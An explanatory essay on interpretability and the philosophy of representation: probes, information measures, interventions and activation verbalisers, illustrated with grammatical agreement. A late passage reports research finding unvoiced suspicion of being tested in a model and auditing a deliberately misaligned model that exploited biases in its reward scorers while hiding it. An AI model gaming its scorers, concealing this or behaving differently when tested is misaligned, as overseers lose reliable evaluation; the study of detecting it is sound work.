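# When a Feature Inside a Trained Network Represents Something

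## What is being claimed when a feature is said to represent something

Interpretability researchers study what trained neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. They often describe the inside of a network as a collection of features, which are patterns in its internal numbers that they treat as units and label with concepts. They say that a feature "represents" its concept, such as the plural, positive sentiment, or the Golden Gate Bridge. The evidence is usually that a simple classifier can predict the concept from the internal numbers. Philosophers of mind and cognitive science have long asked what makes an internal state be about something, and the conditions they commonly propose require more than this evidence shows. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

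The gap between evidence and claim is old by the field's standards. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of such classifiers to 2016 to 2019, when researchers tried to extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a network's layers. That work found many kinds of information inside networks. Researchers have since found far more with newer tools, and by mid-2024 they were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues still urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information.

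### One sentence inside a network

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Suppose it receives the words "The key next to the cabinets". An English verb agrees in number with the head of its subject, here the singular "key", so the model should give "is" a higher probability than "are", even though the plural "cabinets" is closer to the verb. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli et al., 2018) calls an intervening noun like "cabinets" an attractor. Researchers usually count the model as successful if it gives the correct verb form the higher probability, a standard that *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri et al., 2022) also adopts.

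The model converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the sentence from the previous layer's vectors. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a mechanism called attention weighs the other words and mixes information from them into the current vector, so information about "key" can reach the position where the verb is due. Millière (2024) explains both attention and training in *Language Models as Models of Language*. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a large body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Nobody programs in a rule of agreement or reserves a place for grammatical number, so if the model tracks number, researchers have to find out where and how.

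An activation is the vector that a layer produces at a given position. In BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanked-out words, each activation has 768 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector *v* of length one, and the product *v·h* (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) measures how far an activation *h* lies along it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a trained network's activations without changing the network. To study grammatical number, for example, they run many sentences through the model, record the activation at some layer, label each activation "singular" or "plural", and fit the probe to predict the label. A linear probe computes *w·h + b* and predicts "plural" when the result is above zero, so its weights *w* define a direction. If the probe also does well on new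 sentences, grammatical number is decodable from that layer.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require a concept chosen beforehand. It is a second network, trained separately, that rewrites each activation as an approximate sum, *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ. The directions *d* come from a learned dictionary, usually with many more entries than the activation has dimensions, and nearly all the coefficients *f* are zero for any one input. Researchers then inspect the texts on which a given coefficient is large and name its direction after what those texts have in common. If the texts were sentences with plural subjects, for example, researchers would label the direction "plural subject".

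Probes and autoencoders only describe a network's activations. In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the network is running and observe the effect on its output. Hao and Linzen did this to BERT in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023). They used linear probes to find a small set of directions *b*₁ to *b*ₖ that separate singular from plural subjects, measured the coordinate λ of the activation *h* along each, and replaced *h* with *h* − α(λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₖ*b*ₖ). Setting α to 1 erases the coordinates, setting it to 2 reverses their signs, and larger values push the activation further in the reversed direction. With eight directions and α at 5, applied at every position in layer 8, BERT went from choosing the correct verb form 91.7% of the time to choosing the incorrect one 84.6% of the time. Schiffman got a similar reversal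 in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026) by changing activations along a single direction in six language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. On "The key next to the cabinets", the change cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

### Features, vehicles and contents

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists four uses. Early work applied the word to individual neurons, each of which is one entry of the activation, but this use became less common once researchers saw how many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Others apply it to directions, such as the number direction that Schiffman found. Today the word most often refers to the dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers who trace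 circuits, which are subnetworks that together carry out a task, use it for the circuit's nodes. Marks and colleagues, whose work Millière summarises, found circuits of fewer than 100 nodes in a small model that account for much of its behaviour on agreement. Some parts of these circuits detect the number of the main subject, some detect the start of an intervening phrase, and others carry the number information past that phrase.

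These uses do not reliably refer to the same objects, and even within one use the number of features can vary. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, discuss "feature splitting", where the experimenter's choices determine whether an autoencoder yields a few coarse features or many fine ones, with no principled basis for preferring one result. They doubt that a network has a single true decomposition, and think that different decompositions can serve different explanatory aims. If they are right, the question of which feature in a given model represents the plural may have several good answers.

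A second, deeper confusion is that "feature" can mean either something inside the network or something in the input. Neurons, directions, dictionary elements and circuit nodes are all inside the network, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) likewise reserves "feature" for a unit in the autoencoder. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) instead defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and calls the direction a "feature vector". Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, found both usages within single papers. Olah and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on circuits, write that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something in a network, but they also write of neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features are those of dogs.

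Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, and it has a location in the network, a magnitude, causes and effects. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it can be right or wrong about the case at hand. For example, an activation on the plural side of the number direction is a candidate vehicle, and "the subject is plural" is a candidate content. If the activation falls on the plural side for "The key next to the cabinets", that content is false because the subject, "key", is singular, even though the network computed the activation exactly as its weights determine.

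Iwan Williams points out that the distinction also separates the question of what a model represents from the question of which parts of it do the representing. Most of what Hao and Linzen report concerns vehicles. In BERT, the encoding of number starts at the subject's position and ends at the verb's. In the top layers, changing activations along directions fitted at the subject's position had no effect on the verb, whereas changing them along directions fitted at the verb's position reduced accuracy to 7.6%. It is harder to say what the vehicle in those top layers means. It might mean that the subject is plural or that a plural verb is due, and the two go together in grammatical text. Schiffman found that reversing the number direction during longer stretches of writing also disturbed words that had played no part in defining it, such as "has" and "have", and takes this to support a general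 variable for grammatical number. The finding is evidence against a content tied to "is", "are", "was" and "were", but it does not settle whether the content is the number of the subject or the number of the coming verb.

### Representation as a label and as an explanation

"Representation" is ambiguous too. In machine learning it often just means "intermediate activation", so any internal state of a network is a representation by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) contrasts this very thin use with the one current in philosophy of cognitive science, where representations are used in explanations. In this explanatory sense, saying that a system represents a property supports claims such as "if it had not represented the property, it would have failed at the task".

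Harding argues that many explanations of language models already presuppose the explanatory sense. In one of her examples, BERT has been fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion may be false, but it can't be either true or false without an account of what it means for a network to represent a word's part of speech, and to represent it incorrectly.

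Saying that a component represents something in the explanatory sense does not imply that the model as a whole believes or understands anything. Nor does the explanatory sense guarantee that networks contain such representations. Harding finds it compelling that current models represent linguistic properties, but she allows that all talk of networks representing properties could be misleading. In that case, we could accurately describe a network's arithmetic and how it maps inputs to outputs, but there would be no true intermediate description in terms of properties it represents.

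In Harding's general setting for testing such claims, a system *S* maps an input *s* to an output *S(s)*. The system is divided into an upstream part, which computes the activation *h(s)* from the input, and a downstream part, which computes the output from *h(s)*. The setting also includes a task and a property. The task is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is, and the property has a correct label for every input. If the property is subject number, the upstream part might be everything up to layer 8 and the downstream part the layers above it. The inputs are sentences that break off before the verb, and an output is good if it gives the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. Harding's candidate vehicle is the whole pattern of activations that the task's inputs produce, one activation for each input.

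This setting is simplified, because cutting a network at one activation can miss other routes from input to output. When Hao and Linzen intervened in layer 8 at the subject's position alone, accuracy fell only to 57.5%, because other positions also carried the subject's number. The researcher also stipulates the task, which Harding notes need not be one the model was optimised for. Explaining where the task's standard of success then comes from is left to theories of function.

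Within this setting she proposes three conditions, each of which she also states formally in terms of probes and interventions:

- **Information.** The pattern of activations bears information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property of some input.

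A system's use of a feature helps explain why the system succeeds, and misrepresentation helps explain why it sometimes fails, which is often what researchers most want to know about a language model. Harding draws the conditions from views that many philosophers share. She offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

### Information, usability and use

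Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) work across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In *Use and usability*, they sort what researchers in these fields mean by "representation" into three levels, without favoring any one meaning.

At Level 1, representation is just information: an internal state represents anything it depends on statistically, so long as the dependence is not spurious. A person's heart rate therefore represents their excitement. A researcher working at this level can ask which layers of a model carry information about subject number, or how far that information is entangled with other information, without first settling what a representation is. But Level 1 has no principle for identifying errors. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses who reaches to the wrong side of an object. The wearer's visual states carry as much information about the object's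 location as anyone else's, so measuring that information does not reveal the mistake. Level 1 also does little to narrow down what a state represents. An activation that correlates with plural subjects will also correlate with plural verbs, and with words like "these" and "many" earlier in the sentence, and at Level 1 it represents all of them.

Level 2 adds that the information should be usable, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals, in a format the rest of the system could exploit, or both. The retina's output contains information about which object is in view, but that information becomes linearly decodable only after much further processing. Successful linear probes are typical Level 2 evidence, and they support accounts of how a model could get agreement right.

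Level 2 also allows for error, once someone has specified a task. Suppose that a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to electric outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, it accurately represents "face or face-like object". But if its task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. Whether a response counts as a misrepresentation therefore depends on what the researcher assumes about the system's tasks and the decoders available to it, and Level 2 provides no way to settle disputes over those assumptions. It also cannot distinguish a state that drives behaviour from one that can be decoded perfectly but has no causal effects.

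Level 3, representation as used, requires a state to make a causal difference to what happens downstream. The experiments in which Hao and Linzen and Schiffman reversed the verb provide this kind of evidence. It lets a researcher ask how a model chooses between "is" and "are", and which internal state was responsible for a particular wrong verb. Such evidence is hard to get from brains. Researchers can intervene anywhere in an artificial network, which removes much of the practical obstacle, but knowing what a state causes may not settle what it represents. Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists identified the cells behind a frog's strike at its prey decades ago, yet researchers still dispute whether those cells represent frog food or small moving objects. Level 3 also leaves out states that do not yet influence behaviour but will matter for later learning, such as a foreign phrase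 that someone has memorised by sound.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and they deny that each simply contains the one before. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they used when thinking about representation and which they used when publishing. Some thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that at least some researchers think of representation in a stronger sense than their published evidence can support. Baker and colleagues advise computer scientists to be precise about which level they mean.

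Baker and colleagues think that, with so many useful notions of representation available, it matters less which of them is really representation. They may well be right about the word. If someone says that layer 8 represents grammatical number, and means only that a linear probe can find it there, a good probe is enough to support the claim. But to say that a model wrote "are" because it represented a singular subject as plural is to claim that an internal state had a particular content, helped produce the verb, and was mistaken. We need to know what conditions would justify a claim like that. We also need to know whether information, use and the possibility of error are enough to make the content "plural subject", when "plural verb due" or "plural noun nearby" might fit the same activations.

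## What a successful probe shows

A probe that predicts subject number from a layer's activations shows that the activations carry information about subject number. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the classic account of this relation in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), where a signal carries information about what it reliably depends on. He defined a signal as carrying the information that something is F if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is F is 1, and without the signal that probability would be lower. If a fuel gauge works in such a way that it reads half full only when the tank is half full, that reading carries the information that the tank is half full, whether or not the driver looks at it.

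Dretske set the probability at 1 partly so that information could pass along a chain. A fuel gauge's needle carries information about the fuel through an electric current, and if every link allowed a small chance of error, the errors would add up. This standard is hard for a trained network to meet. If even one singular subject in a thousand puts an activation on the plural side of the number direction, landing on that side does not carry the information that the subject is plural. At most it carries the information that the subject is either plural or one of the singular subjects with that effect, which is how the disjunction problem arises. Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false, so he needed further conditions to get from information to content, which can be false.

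Researchers who use probes work with a graded notion, Shannon's mutual information. Let *Z* be the label of a property and *h* the activation, for an input picked at random. The entropy H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*) measures in bits how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the activation. H(*Z*|*h*) measures the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the difference:

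I(*Z*;*h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z*|*h*)

Harding's information condition starts from this quantity, which depends on the inputs the researcher chooses as well as on the layer. If the sentences contain no attractors, so that the noun nearest the verb is always the subject, the layer carries exactly as much information about the nearest noun's number as about the subject's, and no probe could tell the two apart. Probes for whether a statement is true have had the same problem.

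### From loss to bits

Calculating H(*Z*|*h*) directly would take the true probability of each label given each activation, which nobody has, but a probe supplies a bound. For every activation, the probe outputs a probability for each label. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, and this loss has two parts:

loss = H(*Z*|*h*) + average D(*p*‖*g*)

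Here *p* is the true distribution of labels given the activation and *g* is the probe's. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *g* departs from *p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the probe's probabilities are exactly right. The loss is therefore at least as large as H(*Z*|*h*), and it follows that

I(*Z*;*h*) ≥ H(*Z*) − loss

A better probe raises this bound, but no probe can raise it above the true value, as long as the researcher measures the loss on enough new inputs.

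If half the subjects are singular and half plural, H(*Z*) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about grammatical number. If 90% of the subjects are singular, H(*Z*) is only about 0.47 bits, and the same loss shows that the activations carry at least about 0.17 bits.

Accuracy can mislead far more. With the 90/10 split, a probe that ignores the activation and always gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 is right 90% of the time. Its loss is 0.47 bits, the same as the labels' entropy, so the lower bound on mutual information is zero. If the probe always gives "singular" a probability of 0.99, it is still right 90% of the time, but its loss rises to 0.68 bits and the bound drops to −0.21. A negative bound is useless because mutual information is never negative. It does not show that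 the activations lack the information, since a better probe might have found it.

Following Pimentel and colleagues (2020), Harding uses the bound to make her condition testable. By her test, activations bear information about a property if researchers can find a probe whose test loss is below some threshold. She also points out that mutual information belongs to the whole pattern of activations. A single activation, taken alone, is a constant and so carries zero bits. To measure how informative one activation is, she has to fix a probe and measure how certain its prediction is. If the probe is certain that the subject of "The key next to the cabinets" is plural, the activation gets the highest possible score, just as it would if the probe were certain of the correct answer, singular. Dretske's information, by contrast, guarantees truth in the individual case.

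### Why the condition is cheap

A layer computes its activations *h* from the input *s* using fixed weights, so *h* cannot contain more information about a property *Z* of the input than *s* does. This is the data-processing inequality, I(*Z*;*h*) ≤ I(*Z*;*s*). The layer loses no information if it is injective, meaning that it maps distinct inputs to distinct activations, because each activation then determines which input produced it. For any property that the text determines, H(*Z*|*h*) is then zero and the mutual information is as high as it can be. An injective layer therefore carries full information about the subject's grammatical number, and also about whether the prompt contains an odd number of letters.

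*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), almost never discard information about their input. With probability one, any two different prompts give different final-layer activations at the last position. People had often assumed that the network as a whole discards information, because many steps inside it can map different inputs to the same result.

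The proof treats the model as a function of its parameters θ. For two different prompts, let d(θ) be the squared distance between their last activations. The parts of a standard transformer are real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, so d is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One setting of the parameters that gives the prompts different last activations rules out the first case. If the prompts differ before the last position, for example, Nikolaou and colleagues set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of giving the two prompts the same last activation. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume to one with none, so training does not produce such collisions either.

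Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. Their algorithm recovers a prompt exactly from a layer's activations at all positions. At each position in turn, it tries tokens until one reproduces the observed activation. They have no efficient method for recovering the prompt from the last activation alone, although the theorem guarantees that this activation determines the prompt.

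The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and exact real numbers, whereas actual models compute with finite precision, and deliberate rounding can create collisions. It does not cover BERT, which processes text in both directions. And since a decoder-only model cannot use later words, its activation at "key" carries no information about which words come next beyond what the preceding words already give. Even with these limits, information is plentiful. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the model's output, so that different prompts almost surely give different probabilities for the next token. Those probabilities therefore also carry full information about whether the prompt has an odd number of letters, yet nobody would say that they represent it. Injectivity does not determine how hard the information is to extract. *Recovering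 Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats this as the whole difficulty of inverting a model, because each set of activations has exactly one correct prompt and the task is to compute it efficiently.

Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should always use the best probe they can build, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. They were right about how to estimate that quantity. But for a decoder-only model, we now know the answer in advance for any property that the text fixes, apart from the effects of rounding, so a more powerful probe could only confirm it.

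### Limiting the reader

Most researchers have limited their probes, usually to linear ones, which can only separate the labels with a flat boundary. One justification is that a powerful probe, given enough information about the words, could itself learn to find the subject and determine whether it is singular or plural, so its success would show little about the network. Another is that information in linear form is easier for the rest of the network to use, though Baker and colleagues treat this as an assumption of the analysis.

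Harding adds that restricted probes help researchers decide where to look for the vehicle. Expressive probes succeed at many layers, but restricted ones often succeed only over a run of intermediate layers, which are then better candidates. Researchers can use a linear probe this way even if they suspect that the network reads the information non-linearly.

Even a linear probe can memorise labels. If "the" is always labelled "determiner", the probe only has to recognise the word to get the label right. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this. They gave each word type a random label, so that "key" might be labelled a verb wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on the random labels. These labels contain no information about grammar, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy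 on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, and is weaker evidence than one that scores 94% and 60%, which has a selectivity of 34 points.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to track 12 lexical, syntactic and semantic concepts in two Pythia models. Harding sees control tasks as resting on the assumption that the network's later layers could not be reading the property by memorisation, so a probe that can memorise is a poor stand-in for them. This assumption seems doubtful for some properties, because a large transformer has ample room to store facts about individual words, and one of those facts could be that "cabinets" is plural. Selectivity measures how far the probe could have relied on memorisation, but the later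 layers might rely on it too.

Another baseline is to run the same probe on a network with random weights, which measures what training contributed. This matters because people who say a network represents subject number usually mean that it learned to. Zhang and Bowman reported in 2018 that untrained networks did strikingly well on syntactic labels when the probe had plenty of training data, and much worse when it had little. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem helps explain how an untrained network can do well. A decoder-only transformer is already injective before training, so training can only change how easily a given reader extracts information about the prompt, not add to that information.

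Wang and colleagues made a finer comparison, probing at 19 points between the first training step and step 143,000. They also measured how strongly the model's prediction error responds to changes along the probe's directions, relative to random directions and to the control task. This sensitivity reached its first peak before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For several concepts it then fell while the probe's score levelled off, so the relation between a direction and the model's predictions can change even when the probe's score is steady.

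In 2020, Xu and colleagues gave the idea of a limited reader a general form, which they called usable information. The researcher chooses a family *V* of decoders. H_*V*(*Z*|*h*) is the lowest expected loss that any decoder in the family can reach with access to the activation, and H_*V*(*Z*) is the lowest it can reach without access. Usable information is

I_*V*(*h*→*Z*) = H_*V*(*Z*) − H_*V*(*Z*|*h*)

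If *V* contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the usable information can be zero even when the mutual information is not. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the subject is plural exactly when the coordinates agree. The activation carries 1 bit of information about the subject's number. But no straight line separates the plural cases from the singular ones, and the best linear probe can only give each label a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear decoders is 0 bits.

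If the next layer multiplies the two coordinates, the product is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and a linear probe can distinguish the two perfectly. Usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information stays the same. This gives a meaning to the claim that a network, or a visual system, makes a property explicit as it processes an input. But whether a property counts as explicit then depends on the choice of *V*, and Xu and colleagues' definition does not specify which family to use.

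Harding argues that the right family of probes depends on what the next part of the network can read. In her framework, a probe is a proxy for the downstream system, and it is a plausible one only if it obeys the same constraints. If the downstream system is linear, the probe should be linear too. Otherwise, researchers should prefer the simplest probes that reach a given level of success. She leaves open exactly which probes belong to the family, because researchers know every weight in the downstream system but not how it handles information about grammatical number.

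This bases the limit on how the network works, but it justifies a looser limit than linearity. A linear probe is a reasonable model of what one neuron in the next layer can extract, since the neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. But the whole layer has thousands of neurons, which together can approximate the multiplication in the example, and dozens of layers may follow. All these layers together may be able to extract nearly as much as a powerful probe can. Harding suggests treating one layer at a time as the downstream system, which keeps the set of plausible readout functions small.

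Researchers can also derive a reader from the model itself. The Jacobian lens does this with matrices of derivatives, which describe how small changes in an activation affect later computation. It averages these matrices over many positions to get one linear map per layer, which reads out concepts as tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that computes separate averages for clusters of similar activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. In their tests, this version found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. Neither version needs labels for the concept, so the reader has less opportunity to learn the concept independently. Still, a network may never use information that it could read, and testing whether it does requires interventions.

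### Translating activations into text

Other recent tools use a whole language model, called the verbaliser, to describe an activation from the target model in words. Patchscopes inserts the activation into the verbaliser's processing of a prompt such as "The name of the city is", while Latent Interpretation Tuning trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. Verbalisers are in effect probes with billions of parameters and a wide knowledge of the world. They are hard to interpret for the same reasons as other powerful probes, and their descriptions can also include facts that come from the verbaliser's own knowledge rather than the activation.

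Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested Latent Interpretation Tuning and Patchscopes on questions such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the verbaliser the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3 as both target and verbaliser, the baseline and Latent Interpretation Tuning both averaged 64% over six kinds of question, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With a Ministral model, the baseline got 68%, Latent Interpretation Tuning 61% and Patchscopes 27%. So a verbaliser that had the text did not need the target's activations to answer these questions.

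Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and passed only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. The language model's answers were at least as good as those of Latent Interpretation Tuning on four of the six kinds of question, though worse on athletes' sports and positions. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the target's input and answering from its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave the verbaliser and the target different knowledge, the verbaliser often answered from its own knowledge and made up answers that the target could not have supplied.

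Mutual information cannot show whether the target model has learned a fact. If a person's name determines which country they come from, then an activation that preserves the name carries full information about the country, whether or not the target model has learned the connection. Usable information can distinguish these cases, but only if the probe or verbaliser reading the activation has not already learned the connection itself. The knowledge that makes a verbaliser's descriptions fluent also makes it harder to attribute their content to the target model.

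Natural language autoencoders are meant to avoid this by producing a description of an activation without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a verbaliser to write the description and a second model, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They first fine-tuned both on summaries written by another model, then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that allowed accurate reconstruction. They scored the reconstructions by the fraction of the activations' variance they explain, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after fine-tuning and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of reinforcement learning.

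The two models could have achieved a good reconstruction score by developing a private code, in which words don't mean what they appear to mean. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly. The descriptions also agreed well with the features that sparse autoencoders found. On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though in one case only from 83% to 86%. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five, so these tests are open to the same objection as the questions that Li and colleagues examined.

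The descriptions also contain many false statements, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Broad themes were right more often than details, and true claims recurred across neighbouring tokens more often than false ones. Comparing a description with the passage only tests claims about the text. It is unknown whether the same rules of thumb hold for claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which are the claims people want the tool for.

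Such claims are becoming more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and treats this as a reason to develop monitors that read activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unwritten suspicion of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. They counted a transcript as showing this suspicion if at least one of 50 sampled descriptions did. More than 5% of transcripts showed it on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced it. The rate was 4% in transcripts of ordinary coding work.

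A capable verbaliser might report that the model suspects a test only because the text looks like one. To check, the researchers changed the activations directly, using a direction taken from the difference between prompts that mention testing and prompts that don't. Adding the direction made the suspicion appear more often in the descriptions, and subtracting it made the suspicion appear less often, even on evaluations where the model voiced none. This is better evidence than a correct answer about the input, because the change began inside the network. It does not show how strongly the model suspected a test, and the researchers don't claim that the percentages measure this.

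Their audit of a deliberately misaligned model raises Li and colleagues' question again. The model had learned from invented documents that the systems used to score its answers share certain biases, and had then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Investigating agents equipped with the autoencoder found the cause without access to the training data. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its descriptions could have come from what it had already learned from the documents instead of from the activations. But an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned biased scoring systems, while those trained on later layers mentioned particular biases but not the general idea. Since all the verbalisers started with the same knowledge of the documents, this difference suggests that the activations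 supplied at least part of what they described.

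## Testing whether the network uses what a probe can read

A very small network might have an activation with two coordinates, *t* and *n*. The first, *t*, is +1 if the sentence is in the past tense and −1 if it is in the present. The second, *n*, is +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The later part of the network picks a plural verb if *n* is above zero and a singular verb if *n* is below zero. A linear probe can predict tense from this activation without error, but setting *t* to zero never changes the verb, because the later part of the network doesn't use *t*. Setting *n* to zero leaves the choice of verb to chance.

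Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by removing it and seeing whether the output changes, but this test can fail if the network stores the information twice. For example, an activation might be (*t*, *n*₁, *n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ both give the subject's number, and the score might be *n*₁ + *n*₂, capped at +1 and −1. For a plural subject, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. If a researcher finds *n*₁ with a probe and sets it to zero, the sum falls to 1 but the score stays the same, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the network does not use number. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, note that real models may also represent a feature in more than one place, and that normally inactive back-up components may start working when researchers change the model.

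### Harding's test for use

Harding's use condition is counterfactual. A network uses the information an activation carries about a property if reducing that information, while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, would make the output worse. She defines both "reducing that information" and "otherwise unchanged" in terms of probes that stand in for the later part of the network.

The ablation condition covers the reduction. An intervention *a* replaces the activation *h* with *a*(*h*). It satisfies the condition for a property *Z* if

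H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*)) for every successful probe *g* that is a plausible reader of *Z*

where H is the entropy of the probabilities that the probe gives to the labels. Suppose that in the two-coordinate network a probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.98 when *n* is +1. Its entropy is 0.14 bits. After someone sets *n* to zero, the probe gives each label one half, and the entropy is 1 bit. Shrinking *n* to 0.5 would also satisfy the condition, since any increase is enough. Reversing *n* would not, because the probe would be just as certain as before, only of the other label. Hao and Linzen's reversal of the number directions in BERT is therefore not an ablation in this sense, and Harding treats such edits separately.

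The ablation condition requires every probe to become uncertain because a network may store number twice, as in the earlier example. Setting *n*₁ to zero makes a probe that reads *n*₁ uncertain but doesn't affect a probe that reads *n*₂. The edit therefore fails the condition, and the unchanged output is no evidence that the network ignores number.

The control condition covers the other half. For every other property *Y*, and every successful plausible reader *g* of *Y*, the intervention must leave the probe's predictions nearly the same:

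D(*g*(*h*) ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0

with D again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Harding's example has BERT fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher suspects that BERT does this by using the number of each noun together with a parse, a record of which words depend on which. The researcher removes the information about number, and BERT becomes indifferent between the two verbs, as the hypothesis predicts. But if the edit also scrambled the parse, BERT may simply have lost track of which noun is the subject. The output got worse, and number may have had nothing to do with it.

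If an intervention meets both conditions and the output gets worse by the task's measure, the network uses the information to perform the task on that input. In the two-coordinate network, setting *t* to zero meets both conditions and changes no verb, so the network does not use tense to choose its verbs. The result could differ for another task with a different measure of success.

Researchers can't control for every property, so Harding recommends controlling for those that appear in any plausible explanation of the behaviour, and including too many rather than too few, because extra probes are easy to add. Researchers can also choose the smallest edit that reduces the information and compare its side effects with those of random edits of the same size. Two properties may be so strongly correlated that no edit affects one without the other. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact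 about which one the activations represent.

### Which readers count

This test depends on the set of plausible readers, and Harding calls deciding what belongs in that set an open problem. The later layers process information about many properties at once and have no separate step that decodes number, so we cannot tell from the weights which probe to use as a substitute for them.

If the set of probes is too small, the test produces false negatives. With only linear probes, for example, an intervention can satisfy the ablation condition while the later layers still read number non-linearly, so the output does not change. If the set is too large, no intervention can satisfy both the ablation and control conditions, and the test cannot give a result. This follows from the theorem that different prompts almost surely give different activations. A powerful enough probe could recover the word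 "key" from the activation and work out that it is singular. To prevent this, an intervention would have to remove the identity of the noun, which violates the control condition. The right set is somewhere between these extremes, but to find it researchers need to know how the later layers extract number, which is close to what they hoped to learn from the test.

Harding proposes to approximate the set by training several successful probes of a suitably restricted kind and requiring an intervention to meet the conditions for all of them. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues suggested a probe that helps with spare copies. At each training step they blank out a random part of the activation, so the probe cannot rely on one location. An ordinary probe on (*t*, *n*₁, *n*₂) could put all its weight on *n*₁, but one trained this way has to learn *n*₂ as well. Harding also suggests looking at how an edit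 changes the predictions that can be read from the next layers, before back-up mechanisms can hide its effect.

### Removing linguistic information from BERT

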